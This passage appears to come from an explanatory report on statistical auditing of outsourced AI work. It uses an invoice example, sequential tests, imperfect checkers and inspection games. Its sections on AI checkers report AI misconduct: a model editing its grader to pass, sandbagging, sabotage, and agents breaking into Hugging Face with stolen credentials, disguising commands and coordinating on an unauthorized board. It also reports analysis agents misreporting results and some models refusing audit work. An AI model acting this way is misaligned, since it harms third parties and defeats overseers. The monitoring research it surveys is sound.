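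*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) applies confidence sequences to risk-limiting election audits. In such an audit, officials draw paper ballots at random until they have enough evidence that the announced winner won, or until they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the highest chance that a wrong result will survive the audit.

For a race between Alice and Bob, the method scores a vote for Alice as 1, a vote for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. Alice won if the average over all N ballots is above ½. To test a possible average μ, the auditor multiplies the money after ballot i by

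1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − Cᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the score of the ballot and λᵢ is the size of the bet, which the auditor sets before drawing it. Cᵢ is the average the undrawn ballots would have if μ were correct, or Nμ minus the scores so far, divided by the number of ballots left. This keeps the bet fair even though officials never draw the same ballot twice. The audit certifies Alice's win once the whole interval lies above ½.

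The auditor can use the announced vote totals to choose λᵢ. Large errors in those totals can make the audit much longer, but they don't raise the risk limit. Similarly, a client could base its bets on the vendor's claimed error rate without having to trust it.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an audit of the 2019 Canadian federal election in the district of Waterloo, Ontario, where the Liberals received 31,085 of 63,708 votes. The audit compares the Liberals with each of six rivals and certifies their win after about 160 ballots. The example assumes the official count is correct, so it shows how quickly an audit can confirm a true result with a comfortable margin.

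For the invoices, the client would score a defective invoice as 1 and a sound one as 0, and accept the batch once the whole interval lies below the tolerable error rate. The client would be unlikely to pay $150,000 for the equivalent of a full count, so it needs a rule for batches that never reach that point, such as returning them to the vendor.

### Adaptive audits of AI systems

AI developers often test a system on 10 to 50 cases, choosing each case in light of earlier results and stopping when they feel they have seen enough. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), such a test can show that the system has a failure mode, which the paper defines as a subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of all cases and has an average score below a target. The test can't establish the average error rate, because the tester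 deliberately looks for failures.

The method tests two opposing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, and the auditor's is that the auditor's search will settle on one within a budget of m cases. The auditor keeps a running bet against each and stops when either bet's value reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% risk of error. The auditor concludes that a failure mode exists if the first bet reaches that value, and that the system has passed this particular audit if the second does. The paper proves that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's hypothesis before case m, so the second bet starts only then.

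The risk of a false conclusion stays at or below α no matter how the auditor picks cases or when it stops. But a pass is weak evidence if the auditor searches badly. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 science questions and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. The target accuracy was 85%, but in the worst version the system's chemistry accuracy was 25% to 40%. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who had to find the weakness needed more, and those who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty system.

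A second experiment used a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor started without these figures but learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement. A client could search in the same way for a type of invoice that the vendor codes badly.

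Other recent work also uses sequential tests to reduce checking. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, study outside auditors who can only query a deployed model. González et al., in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, report finding violations of a privacy guarantee with a few hundred examples instead of 50,000. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, applies Wald's test to AI agents and reports 78% fewer trials than with fixed sample sizes. The size of the reduction depends on how far the two rates are from each other and from the true rate. In the invoice example, Wald's test needs about 35% fewer checks on careful batches and 56% fewer on shortcut batches.

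### Relaxing and tightening checks between batches

A client who buys regularly can use a vendor's record to decide how much to check. Under the switching rules in US military standard 105D and its successors, the buyer tightens checks after two rejections within five consecutive batches and returns to normal checks after five acceptances in a row. After ten acceptances in a row, the buyer may reduce checking if production is steady, but only until a batch is rejected.

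The rules give the supplier a reason to keep its quality up. ISO (1991), in a standard for sequential sampling, describes the refusal of poor batches as "economic and psychological pressure" on the supplier. Reduced checks also save the client money. Suppose the client normally uses the 127-check plan but, after ten accepted batches, makes only 30 checks and allows one error. This cuts the cost from $1,905 to $450. A careful batch passes about 96% of the time under either plan.

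A shortcut batch passes the normal check 5% of the time and the reduced check 46% of the time. A vendor who knows the rule can work carefully until the client switches to reduced checks, then take the shortcut until a batch fails. On average, 0.84 shortcut batches pass before the first rejection, compared with 0.05 under normal checks. Each one saves the vendor $6,000 before any penalty. But the vendor must first build a good record, and even with careful work it has only a 67% chance of passing ten normal checks in a row.

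The client can make this harder by keeping some full checks in the reduced phase. If it flips a coin for each batch after delivery and applies the full check on heads, a shortcut batch passes about 25% of the time. The average cost rises to about $1,180 per batch.

### When the vendor changes its model

Switching rules rely on the next batch coming from much the same process as the last. An AI vendor's process can change overnight without the vendor meaning any harm, for example when its supplier updates the model. Bhardwaj describes a support system that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday after a silent update. The paper gives no documented case behind those figures, but the mechanism is plausible. After such a change, ten earlier good batches are evidence only about the old system.

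Suppose an update raises the defect rate on the invoices from 1% to 6%, and the client rejects a batch when failures reach a set limit. The table assumes that the client recovers its losses on the batch it rejects, but each shortcut-quality batch it accepts before then costs it an additional $25,000.

| Checks per batch | Failures that trigger rejection | False alarms per careful batch | Average batches until rejection | Batches for a 95% chance of rejection | Average extra loss before rejection |
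|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.4% | 8.5 | 24 | $188,000 |
| 30 | 2 | 3.6% | 1.8 | 4 | $21,000 |
| 60 | 3 | 2.2% | 1.4 | 3 | $10,000 |
| 127 | 4 | 3.9% | 1.05 | 1 | $1,300 |

Ten checks per batch cost only $150, but the change would probably go unnoticed for months if batches arrived every two weeks. False alarms also add up across batches, much as they do with peeking. Over 20 careful batches, the 127-check plan has a 55% chance of at least one false rejection, so a single rejection doesn't prove that the model has changed.

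Pooling the results of all past batches makes a new problem harder to see. After 20 careful batches with 60 checks each, the client will have found about 12 defects in 1,200 checks. If the defect rate then jumps to 6%, the overall average takes another five batches to reach 2%. A cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this problem by keeping a running score. With the rates from Wald's test, the client adds 1.79 to the score for each defect and subtracts 0.052 for each sound invoice. The score never falls below zero, so a long good record can't offset later defects. The client investigates when the score passes a set limit.

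The client can also test directly for a change in behavior. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a model's current outputs with those of an earlier version. Its anytime-valid test limits false alarms and, under weak assumptions, eventually detects any change in the behavior it measures. The test shows only that the behavior has changed, so the client still has to find out whether the work is worse. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally for monitoring AI systems throughout their use.

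An update can also arrive partway through a batch. If it comes after 7,000 of the 10,000 invoices, the batch contains about 250 defects, and the 127-check plan accepts it 61% of the time. If the client knows the processing order, it can sample the early and late invoices separately. It can also require the vendor to report model changes, and go back to full checks after each one. This doesn't help if the vendor's own supplier changes the model without telling the vendor.

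## What happens to the guarantee when the check itself makes mistakes?

The formulas so far assumed a perfect check, but real reviewers miss some defects and reject some sound items. Missed defects weaken the guarantee by an amount the client can calculate. False alarms can do more damage, because sound items usually far outnumber defective ones.

### Missed defects

A random draw picks a defective item with probability D/N, and the reviewer then notices the defect with probability r. One check therefore exposes a defect with probability rD/N, and the chance that n checks expose none is about

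(1 − rD/N)^n.

With r = 0.9, a batch with 6% defects gives the same results as a batch with 5.4% defects and a perfect check. The earlier formulas therefore still work if the client replaces the error rate p with rp. After n clean checks, the rule of three puts rp below 3/n, so the error rate itself is below about 3/(rn). These are the figures for a very large batch, at 95% confidence:

| Detection rate r | Upper bound after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed to rule out 5% | Clean checks needed to rule out 1% |
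|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 59 | 299 |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 66 | 332 |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 85 | 427 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 119 | 598 |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 598 | 2,995 |

If the sample contains defects, the client divides the usual upper bound by r. Two defects in 300 checks give a bound of 2.1% with a perfect check and 2.3% with r = 0.9.

A client can make up for a poor check with a larger sample, but a better check may be cheaper. If each check has a 50% chance of catching a defect (r = 0.5), ruling out a 1% defect rate with 95% confidence takes 598 checks, which cost $8,970 at $15 each. At r = 0.9 it takes 332, so the client could pay up to $27 per check and still spend less.

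### Defects that no check of the result can reveal

The detection rate r is an average over different kinds of defect, and it can be zero for some of them. Suppose the bookkeeper's guide to the ledger is out of date and gives the wrong account for software subscriptions. The bookkeeper will approve every subscription that the vendor coded to that account. For these invoices r = 0, the bound 3/(rn) is infinite, and re-checking all 10,000 invoices would find none of these errors. A second bookkeeper with the same guide would miss them too. The client needs a different kind of check, such as comparing the guide with the current ledger.

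Suppose the bookkeeper misses all errors in subscriptions but catches all others. If subscriptions account for a tenth of all defects, r, the share of defects caught, is 0.9. If they account for half of the defects in the next batch, perhaps because the vendor changed its model, r drops to 0.5 even though the bookkeeper works as before. A vendor that deliberately hides its defects can push r toward zero.

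Software teams face a similar problem when AI agents write both the code and the tests. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. Over months, reviewers come to judge what is normal by the code, tests and documentation that agents have written. If an agent consistently overlooks certain errors, the tests it writes will miss those errors too. The analysis uses the AI companies' public disclosures to show how this could happen, but doesn't measure how often it does.

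### False alarms

Suppose someone applies a check with r = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate f of 5% to all 10,000 invoices in a careful batch. It rejects 90 of the 100 defective invoices and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 90 of the 585 rejected invoices, about 15%, are defective. In a shortcut batch, the same check rejects 540 defective and 470 sound invoices, so about 53% of the rejected invoices are defective.

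False alarms can ruin an acceptance plan. The plan from the second section checks 127 invoices and accepts the batch if no more than three fail.

| Type of check | Careful batch accepted | Shortcut batch accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | 5% |
| r = 0.9, no false alarms | 97% | 8% |
| r = 0.9, 5% false alarms | 6% | 0.1% |
| The same, but a rejection counts only if a second reviewer agrees | 95% | 11% |

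If the check only misses defects, the client can bring the risk back to 5% by running 142 checks instead of 127. But if it also raises false alarms 5% of the time, the client will reject almost every batch of careful work. Allowing more failures would help, but the client would then need well over 400 checks, at a cost of more than $6,000, to tell careful work from shortcut work.

A second review of just the rejected invoices is much cheaper, at around $110 for a careful batch, which produces about seven rejections in 127 checks. The figures in the last row of the table hold if the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently. Counting a rejection only when both reviewers reject the invoice cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but it also lowers the detection rate to 0.81, so more shortcut batches pass.

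On harder material, both error rates can be far worse. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors estimated the probability that a transcript of research work contained sabotage. Flagging every transcript they rated at 54% or more would catch 51% of the sabotaged transcripts and 31% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of transcripts contained sabotage, about 1.6% of those flagged at this threshold would be sabotaged. Lowering the threshold to 30% would raise the detection rate to 82% and the false-alarm rate to 73%. After 90 minutes, the chance that auditors found a sabotaged transcript more suspicious than a harmless one was 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.51 after 30 minutes, but there are too few data to show that the extra hour helped.

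### Correcting the estimated error rate

A client who knows r and f can correct the estimate for both kinds of mistake. The share of items that the check rejects, a, consists of detected defects and false alarms:

a = rp + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (a − f)/(r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires r to be greater than f, because otherwise a rejection is not evidence of a defect.

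Suppose the reviewer checks 500 invoices and rejects 29, or 5.8%. If the reviewer rejects 90% of incorrect invoices (r = 0.9) and 5% of correct ones (f = 0.05), the estimated error rate is (0.058 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or about 0.9%. If the reviewer rejects only 20 invoices, the formula gives −1.2%, which the client would round up to zero. Negative estimates are common when most rejections are false alarms, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from sample to sample.

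The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. For the sample with 29 rejections, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way. A perfect check of 500 invoices would have a margin of roughly 0.9 points at a 1% error rate. The client would need nearly eight times as many imperfect checks to match that precision. Dividing by r − f magnifies the margin, and the increase would be fivefold with the sabotage auditors' rates of 51% and 31%.

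The client also has to estimate r and f, usually from items whose correct answers it already knows. If it tests the reviewer on m₁ defective items and m₀ sound ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + p²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)².

With 100 test items of each kind, the margin in the example grows from 2.4 to about 5.5 points. Almost all of the increase comes from the last term, because p² is tiny when defects are rare. Testing the reviewer on 1,000 sound items would reduce the margin to 2.9 points, but adding defective items would hardly change it.

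When a sample comes back clean, the uncertainty that matters is in r, the checker's detection rate. Suppose a bookkeeper catches 45 of 50 planted errors and then finds nothing wrong in 300 random invoices. Treating r = 0.9 as exact gives an upper bound of 1.1% on the share of invoices with errors. But the true r could be as low as 0.78. Splitting the 5% risk equally between the estimate of r and the invoice sample raises the bound to about 1.6%.

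Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the client can instead have two reviewers check the same items separately. If the second reviewer finds 45 real defects and the first finds 36 of those, the first reviewer's estimated detection rate r is 36/45, or 0.8. This estimate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases.

Error rates measured on one set of work may not apply to another. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests an automated auditor that flags an AI agent's record if it judges one action malicious or three actions suspicious. The three-suspicions rule added eight detections and one false alarm on one part of the data, but two detections and five false alarms on another.

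### Human checkers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, false alarms fell as misses rose, because people who seldom see a target become less willing to report one.

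Carefully prepared invoices also contain one defect in a hundred. If rarity reduces detection as much for invoices as for images, a bookkeeper who catches 93% of errors in a test where half the invoices are wrong might catch only 70% in real work. After 300 clean checks, the upper bound would then be 1.4% instead of 1.1%. The size of the effect could differ, since checking an account code is a different task from searching an image. Even so, a client should measure r with test errors that are about as rare as real ones, and the bookkeeper shouldn't know which invoices are tests.

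According to the analysis that Help Net Security describes, reviewers who start by reading the explanation an AI coding agent submits with its code tend to accept the agent's account of what the code does. This conclusion is based on how the review process works, and the analysis includes no measurement of the effect. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper can easily avoid the problem by choosing an account before looking at the vendor's code.

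### AI checkers

An AI checker can read far more than a person can, but the client has to find out how often it errs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun using language models to look for cheating in its tests, but it had no reliable set of known cases to check those models against. METR's *MALT* (2025) provides such a set, with records of AI agents at work that people reviewed and labelled for misbehavior, along with harmless records for comparison.

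In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's test with two of the original auditor models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They kept the prompt close to METR's to make the results comparable. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model edited its grading function so that the model would always pass. The strongest auditors caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it is capable of. These rates measure agreement with human labels, so they don't count misconduct that the human reviewers also missed. The sandbagging cases were also mostly artificial, because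 researchers typically told a model to sabotage the task and then removed that instruction from its recorded reasoning.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the AI auditors are unsuitable when it is important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The second conclusion holds only if the client knows the false-alarm rate accurately. Suppose 1% of a very large set of records contain sandbagging, and the auditor has r = 0.8 and f = 5%. It flags 5.75% of the records, and the Rogan–Gladen formula correctly returns 1%. If the false-alarm rate on these records is 6% but the client assumes 5%, the formula returns 2.3%. Auditing more records would not reduce this error.

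METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which investigators had to rely on AI checkers without yet knowing how reliable the checkers were. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to spot-check this analysis, but individual messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and they often had to accept the analysis without verifying it.

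For a while, no one noticed that one analysis agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and that another had invented differences between two datasets. A search of the records for deception also missed cases in which agents had disguised the commands they ran. After follow-up work turned up some examples, METR searched specifically for tampering and eventually found at least 96 successful cases. The first search therefore had a very low detection rate for a type of misconduct that a narrower search could find.

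A second AI opinion didn't always help. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the change was malicious. Another analysis agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the agent that submitted the change had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on an unauthorized message board. The second-review calculation assumes that checkers make errors independently, which is not true of two checkers with the same bias.

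METR could check some of the work against known answers. Its agents reconstructed when each action took place, and the investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the surrounding ones. Across about 139,000 tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. However, the tests were concentrated in places where known times were plentiful.

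The benchmark in *How good are slop-vestigators* measures how well models can conduct such an investigation. Twelve models received the logs of a different incident, in which AI agents used a German wiki as a message board, and wrote reports of up to 3,000 words. Another model scored the reports by how many findings they shared with a human investigation and how well their summaries matched it. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, although it handed some runs over to the weaker Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%. The scores also depend on what each model included in a short report, so they are not detection rates. But they suggest that a client who asks an AI checker an open question, such as "what went wrong here?", should not treat a problem's absence from the answer as evidence that it didn't happen.

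### When flags outnumber the people who review them

Many clients will use AI to flag suspicious items and people to confirm the flags. Suppose an AI checker with r = 0.9 and f = 5% reads all 10,000 invoices in a shortcut batch and flags 1,010, but the bookkeeper has time to review only 200 of them. If the bookkeeper picks the 200 at random and makes no mistakes, about 107 will be defective. Suppose the client then makes the AI checker more sensitive, which raises r to 0.99 and f to 20%. It flags 2,474 invoices, and a random 200 of these contain only about 48 defects. The chance that any given defect reaches the bookkeeper falls from 18% to 8%, even though the AI checker misses fewer defects.

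Either setting still finds more defects than 200 random checks of the whole batch, which would include about 12 of them. But to bound the number of defects among the unflagged invoices, the client also has to check a random sample of those invoices. In a careful batch, the first setting leaves 9,415 invoices unflagged. If the bookkeeper, with r = 0.9, checks 300 of these and finds no defects, the 9,415 could still contain about 100.

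Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, study how such a backlog affects a party that responds to being monitored. In their model, a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to engage in harmful conduct. If the regulator detects and penalizes the conduct, the firm can stop the conduct or pay to redesign it. The redesigned violation is different enough that the regulator has to detect it again.

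Because penalties have an upper limit, the model has three possible equilibria. The firm may comply from the start, cause harm until the regulator recognizes it and then stop, or redesign the violation each time it is caught. AI monitoring can move the firm from continual redesign to stopping when caught, but only if the regulator's investment exceeds a threshold. Below it, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm, because the regulator keeps catching new versions of the same conduct. The threshold rises if the firm can also use AI to make redesign cheaper.

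The backlog is worse when people must review what the AI flags and have no spare capacity. Jin and colleagues find that the false-alarm rate then matters as much as the intensity of detection. A vendor that changes its shortcut whenever the client objects is in much the same position as the firm in the model, though the client, unlike a regulator, can also replace the vendor.

Even well-funded companies can have little capacity for human review. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the system that monitors the company's internal AI coding agents. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce thirty false alarms from 600 harmless sessions.

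## How often must a vendor be checked if it knows it may be caught?

The sample-size calculations so far treat the number of defects in a batch as fixed. When the vendor expects a check, that number depends on the audit rate. Whether a check is worth $15 to the client depends in turn on what the client thinks the vendor has done.

### The game for one invoice

In the invented example, the shortcut spoils only 6% of invoices. To make the game easier to follow, we now assume that every shortcut spoils the invoice and careful work never does. The other figures stay the same: g = $0.60 per invoice, $15 per check, r = 0.9 and $50 per defect. If the client exposes a defect, it avoids the $50 loss and the vendor loses L. We first take L to be just the $2 fee.

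The table gives each side's average gain or loss on one invoice, compared with careful work that the client leaves unchecked.

| | Client checks | Client does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor works carefully | Vendor $0, client −$15 | Vendor $0, client $0 |
| Vendor takes the shortcut | Vendor −$1.20, client −$20 | Vendor +$0.60, client −$50 |

If the vendor takes the shortcut and the client checks, the vendor saves $0.60 but loses its $2 fee nine times in ten. The client pays $15 for the check and still loses $50 one time in ten. The table leaves out the client's refund, which would change the result only slightly.

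No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the client never checks, the vendor takes the shortcut. If the vendor always takes the shortcut, the client would rather check and lose $20 than not check and lose $50. If the client always checks, the vendor works carefully, so the client stops checking to save $15 per invoice.

The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable, each to just the degree that leaves the other with no better choice. The vendor has no reason to prefer either way of working when the saving equals the expected loss, g = q × r × L. The audit rate must therefore be

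q = g/(rL).

With L = $2, this is 0.60/1.80, or one third. If the vendor loses $20 whenever the client exposes a defect, the result falls to 0.60/18, or about 3.3%.

A check costs the client $15 and saves 0.9 × $50 = $45 if the vendor took the shortcut. The client is therefore indifferent between checking and not checking when the vendor takes the shortcut on 15/45, or one third, of the invoices. The client would check every invoice if the vendor took the shortcut more often than that, and none if it did so less often.

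In this outcome, defects and checks together cost the client an average of $16.67 per invoice, or about $167,000 on the batch, before it pays the vendor. That is more than the $150,000 the client would spend to have its own bookkeeper code every invoice.

### The paradox of penalties

The vendor's loss L affects the audit rate but not the share of shortcuts. Raising L from $2 to $20 cuts the client's checks from 3,333 invoices to 333, but the vendor still takes the shortcut on one third of the batch.

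Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. He argued that economists of crime, including Becker, had treated the chance of being caught as fixed, like the chance of rain, even though police respond to what drivers do. If the fine rises, drivers slow down for a while, the police find less to do and patrol less, and drivers speed up again. In equilibrium, a higher fine reduces enforcement and leaves speeding unchanged.

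Tsebelis shows that making lawful behavior more attractive also lowers enforcement without reducing violations. In the invoice example, suppose the strong model's price falls, cutting the cost of careful work from $1.00 to $0.70. The saving from a shortcut and the audit rate both halve, but the vendor still takes the shortcut on a third of the invoices.

Shortcuts become less common when checks cost the client less. If a check costs $7.50 instead of $15, the share of shortcuts falls from one third to one sixth, because the client is willing to check at a lower level of suspicion. By this reasoning, spending money to make checks cheaper does more good than a tougher contract.

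The paradox also weakens if the vendor pays the penalty to the client. Exposing a shortcut is then worth $50 + L to the client, who is indifferent between checking and not checking when the share of shortcuts is 15/(0.9 × (50 + L)). This share is about 24% at L = $20 and about 11% at L = $100. It falls because a larger penalty gives the client more reason to check. However, the penalty also gives the client a reason to reject sound work.

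*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the same game to one AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate, and the chance that the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs. The paper treats this as a known result and adds that people in laboratory experiments respond to penalties more than the theory predicts.

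How much the paradox matters depends on how the two sides reach the equilibrium. Tsebelis argues that they don't need to be perfectly rational, since people who switch to whatever has worked better recently can also end up there. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) disputes this for groups of limited size. In its model, the shares of violators and inspectors circle around the equilibrium until one type of behavior dies out by chance. High or very light penalties make violations more likely to die out, while intermediate penalties are the most dangerous. If inspectors are extremely rare, the outcome depends not on the penalty or the gain from a violation but on whether violations start above or below the level at which inspecting is worthwhile. These results describe whole populations over a long time, so they could apply to a market with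 many vendors but are of little use for a single contract.

### Announcing the audit rate

The paradox depends on the client not committing in advance to how often it will check. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that an inspector can announce its inspection rate beforehand, but the other party has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word. For example, a client can publish an audit rate of 4%, but a vendor can't tell its client that it plans to spoil a third of the invoices.

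Game theorists call it inspector leadership when the client first commits to an audit rate and the vendor then chooses its best reply. The vendor takes the shortcut if the rate is below g/(rL) and works carefully if it is above. Von Stengel proves that the client's best commitment is to the same rate as in the equilibrium without leadership. At exactly that rate the vendor does equally well either way, but the client can make careful work the better choice by checking slightly more often.

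With L = $20, the client commits to checking 334 of the 10,000 invoices, one more than before. The table compares the outcomes, counting the client's losses from defects and its spending on checks but not the vendor's fee.

| | Share of shortcuts | Invoices checked | Client's average cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, L = $2 | 33% | 3,333 | $167,000 |
| No commitment, L = $20 | 33% | 333 | $167,000 |
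| No commitment, L = $20 paid to the client | 24% | 333 | $119,000 |
| Commitment, L = $2 | 0% | 3,334 | $50,010 |
| Commitment, L = $20 | 0% | 334 | $5,010 |

Almost the same number of checks leads to a very different result because the vendor knows the client will check regardless of what it expects to find. Penalties also have their ordinary effect again, and a tenfold increase in L now saves the client about $45,000 per batch. The vendor is no worse off, since its average gain from shortcuts was already zero.

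A client seldom knows exactly how much a shortcut saves the vendor, so it needs to check more often than its estimate requires. If the saving were $0.80 instead of $0.60, the threshold would be 4.4%, and 334 checks would no longer deter the shortcut. But the vendor can't save more than careful work costs. If the client knows that this cost is $1.00, a rate of 5.6% deters any shortcut that spoils the invoice, at a cost of $8,340. If it knows only that the vendor makes a profit at a fee of $2, careful work must cost less than $2, and a rate of 11.1% is enough.

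False alarms also raise the threshold, because a careful vendor can lose L too. When an item is checked, careful work reduces the chance of losing L only from the detection rate r to the false-alarm rate f, so the threshold becomes g/((r − f)L). With a 5% false-alarm rate and L = $20, it rises from 3.3% to 3.5%, and a careful vendor loses about $350 per batch to mistaken rejections. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find that even with false alarms, announcing the inspection procedure in advance leads to lawful behavior under reasonable assumptions.

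Leadership also fits inspected parties' high rate of compliance better than the mixed equilibrium does. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on data verification, observes that in practice inspected parties act legally in the vast majority of cases. The mixed equilibrium predicts regular violations whenever inspections are costly. This is only weak support for the theory, because habit and honesty could also explain the good behavior.

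Recent work on AI uses the same order of moves. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) considers an auditor who checks whether an AI company has removed someone's data from a model. It compares a game in which the company doesn't know how intensively the auditor will inspect with one in which the auditor announces the intensity first. The company faces the same decision problem in both games, but the auditor who announces first can work out how the company will react to each possible intensity and choose accordingly.

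*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models a principal who commits to an audit rate for each type of report, and assumes that the agents then respond in the way that is worst for the principal. In another version, the principal commits to a rule that sets the rates based on how many agents submit each type. A client could similarly announce that it will check more invoices in any account that the vendor starts using unusually often.

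### Making the commitment believable

Once the vendor has delivered careful work, the client can save $5,010 by skipping the checks without losing anything on that batch. Von Stengel notes that an inspector can lead only if it has the power to commit, because it would otherwise respond to lawful behavior by not inspecting. A vendor that expects the client to skip the checks takes the shortcut again.

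The temptation is even stronger with the example's original figures, under which the shortcut spoils only 6% of invoices. Even in a shortcut batch, a re-check is then worth far less than it costs, so a client that decided afresh each time would never pay for one, and the vendor would always take the shortcut. There would be no mixed equilibrium, and only a client that had committed in advance to checking could deter the vendor. That client would also need a larger L, because each check would expose a shortcut much less often.

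An audit rate in the contract helps only if the vendor can see whether the client keeps to it. To show that it does, the client can return its own codes for all the invoices it re-checked, including the ones that passed. It can also pay an outside bookkeeper in advance for 334 checks, so that skipping them saves nothing. Von Stengel describes the inspector as using a "roulette wheel", meaning any random device whose probabilities the other party can verify, so the vendor would know that the client had not lowered the odds.

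Repeated business gives the client another reason to carry out the checks it promised, since a vendor that sees no checks on one batch may cut corners on the next. This works only if the vendor can notice missing checks. If the client checks in secret and reports only defects, a vendor that hears nothing can't tell whether its work passed or was never checked.

The person who does the checking has a similar incentive to skip the work. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves a version of this for computer networks that pay verifiers to confirm results. If everyone else is honest, the correct verdict is always "Success", so a verifier can report that without checking anything. In the invoice example, a bookkeeper who approves every code without opening the document will be right about nearly every invoice in a carefully coded batch. The client can make this harder by withholding the vendor's code, so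 that the bookkeeper has to supply one.

### A few checks over many batches

A client may have a fixed number of checks to spread over a longer contract. Dresher studied this problem for arms control. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it as a game between a customs inspector, who can inspect on only some days, and a smuggler, who sees each inspection and so knows how many are left.

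Suppose a client orders two batches and has time to check only one thoroughly. Assume that a thorough check always exposes a shortcut, and that the vendor then forfeits its $20,000 fee and the client checks all the vendor's later work. A shortcut saves the vendor $6,000, which is its gain if the shortcut goes unnoticed. If the client exposes the shortcut, losing the fee leaves the vendor with a net loss of $14,000.

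Let p be the chance that the client checks the first batch. A shortcut on the first batch gains the vendor an average of $6,000(1 − p) − $14,000p. If the vendor waits, it gains $6,000 on the second batch if the client has already used its check and nothing otherwise, an average of $6,000p. The two averages are equal at p = 6/26, or about 23%. The client should therefore save its check for the second batch about 77% of the time, because using it early lets the vendor take a shortcut on the second batch without being caught.

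Von Stengel solves the general game by working backwards in this way. With n batches left, m checks left and a caught shortcut costing b times as much as an unnoticed one gains, the chance of checking the next batch is

s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) b^(m − i), for i from 0 to m.

Here b = 14,000/6,000, or about 2.3. For twelve batches and three checks, the client checks the first batch with a probability of 19%, less than the 25% it would use if it spread the checks evenly. The client doesn't need to know whether the vendor has already taken an unnoticed shortcut, because the formula is the same either way. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the gain from each violation.

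If the client commits to this schedule, the vendor works carefully as long as any checks remain, then takes the shortcut on every batch after the last check. Over twelve batches, it takes the shortcut on an average of 1.1 batches with three checks and 0.5 with four. If the client instead checked each batch with a probability just above 30%, it would make about 3.6 checks on average and deter every shortcut, because the vendor could never know that no checks remained. But the client wouldn't know in advance how many checks it would have to pay for.

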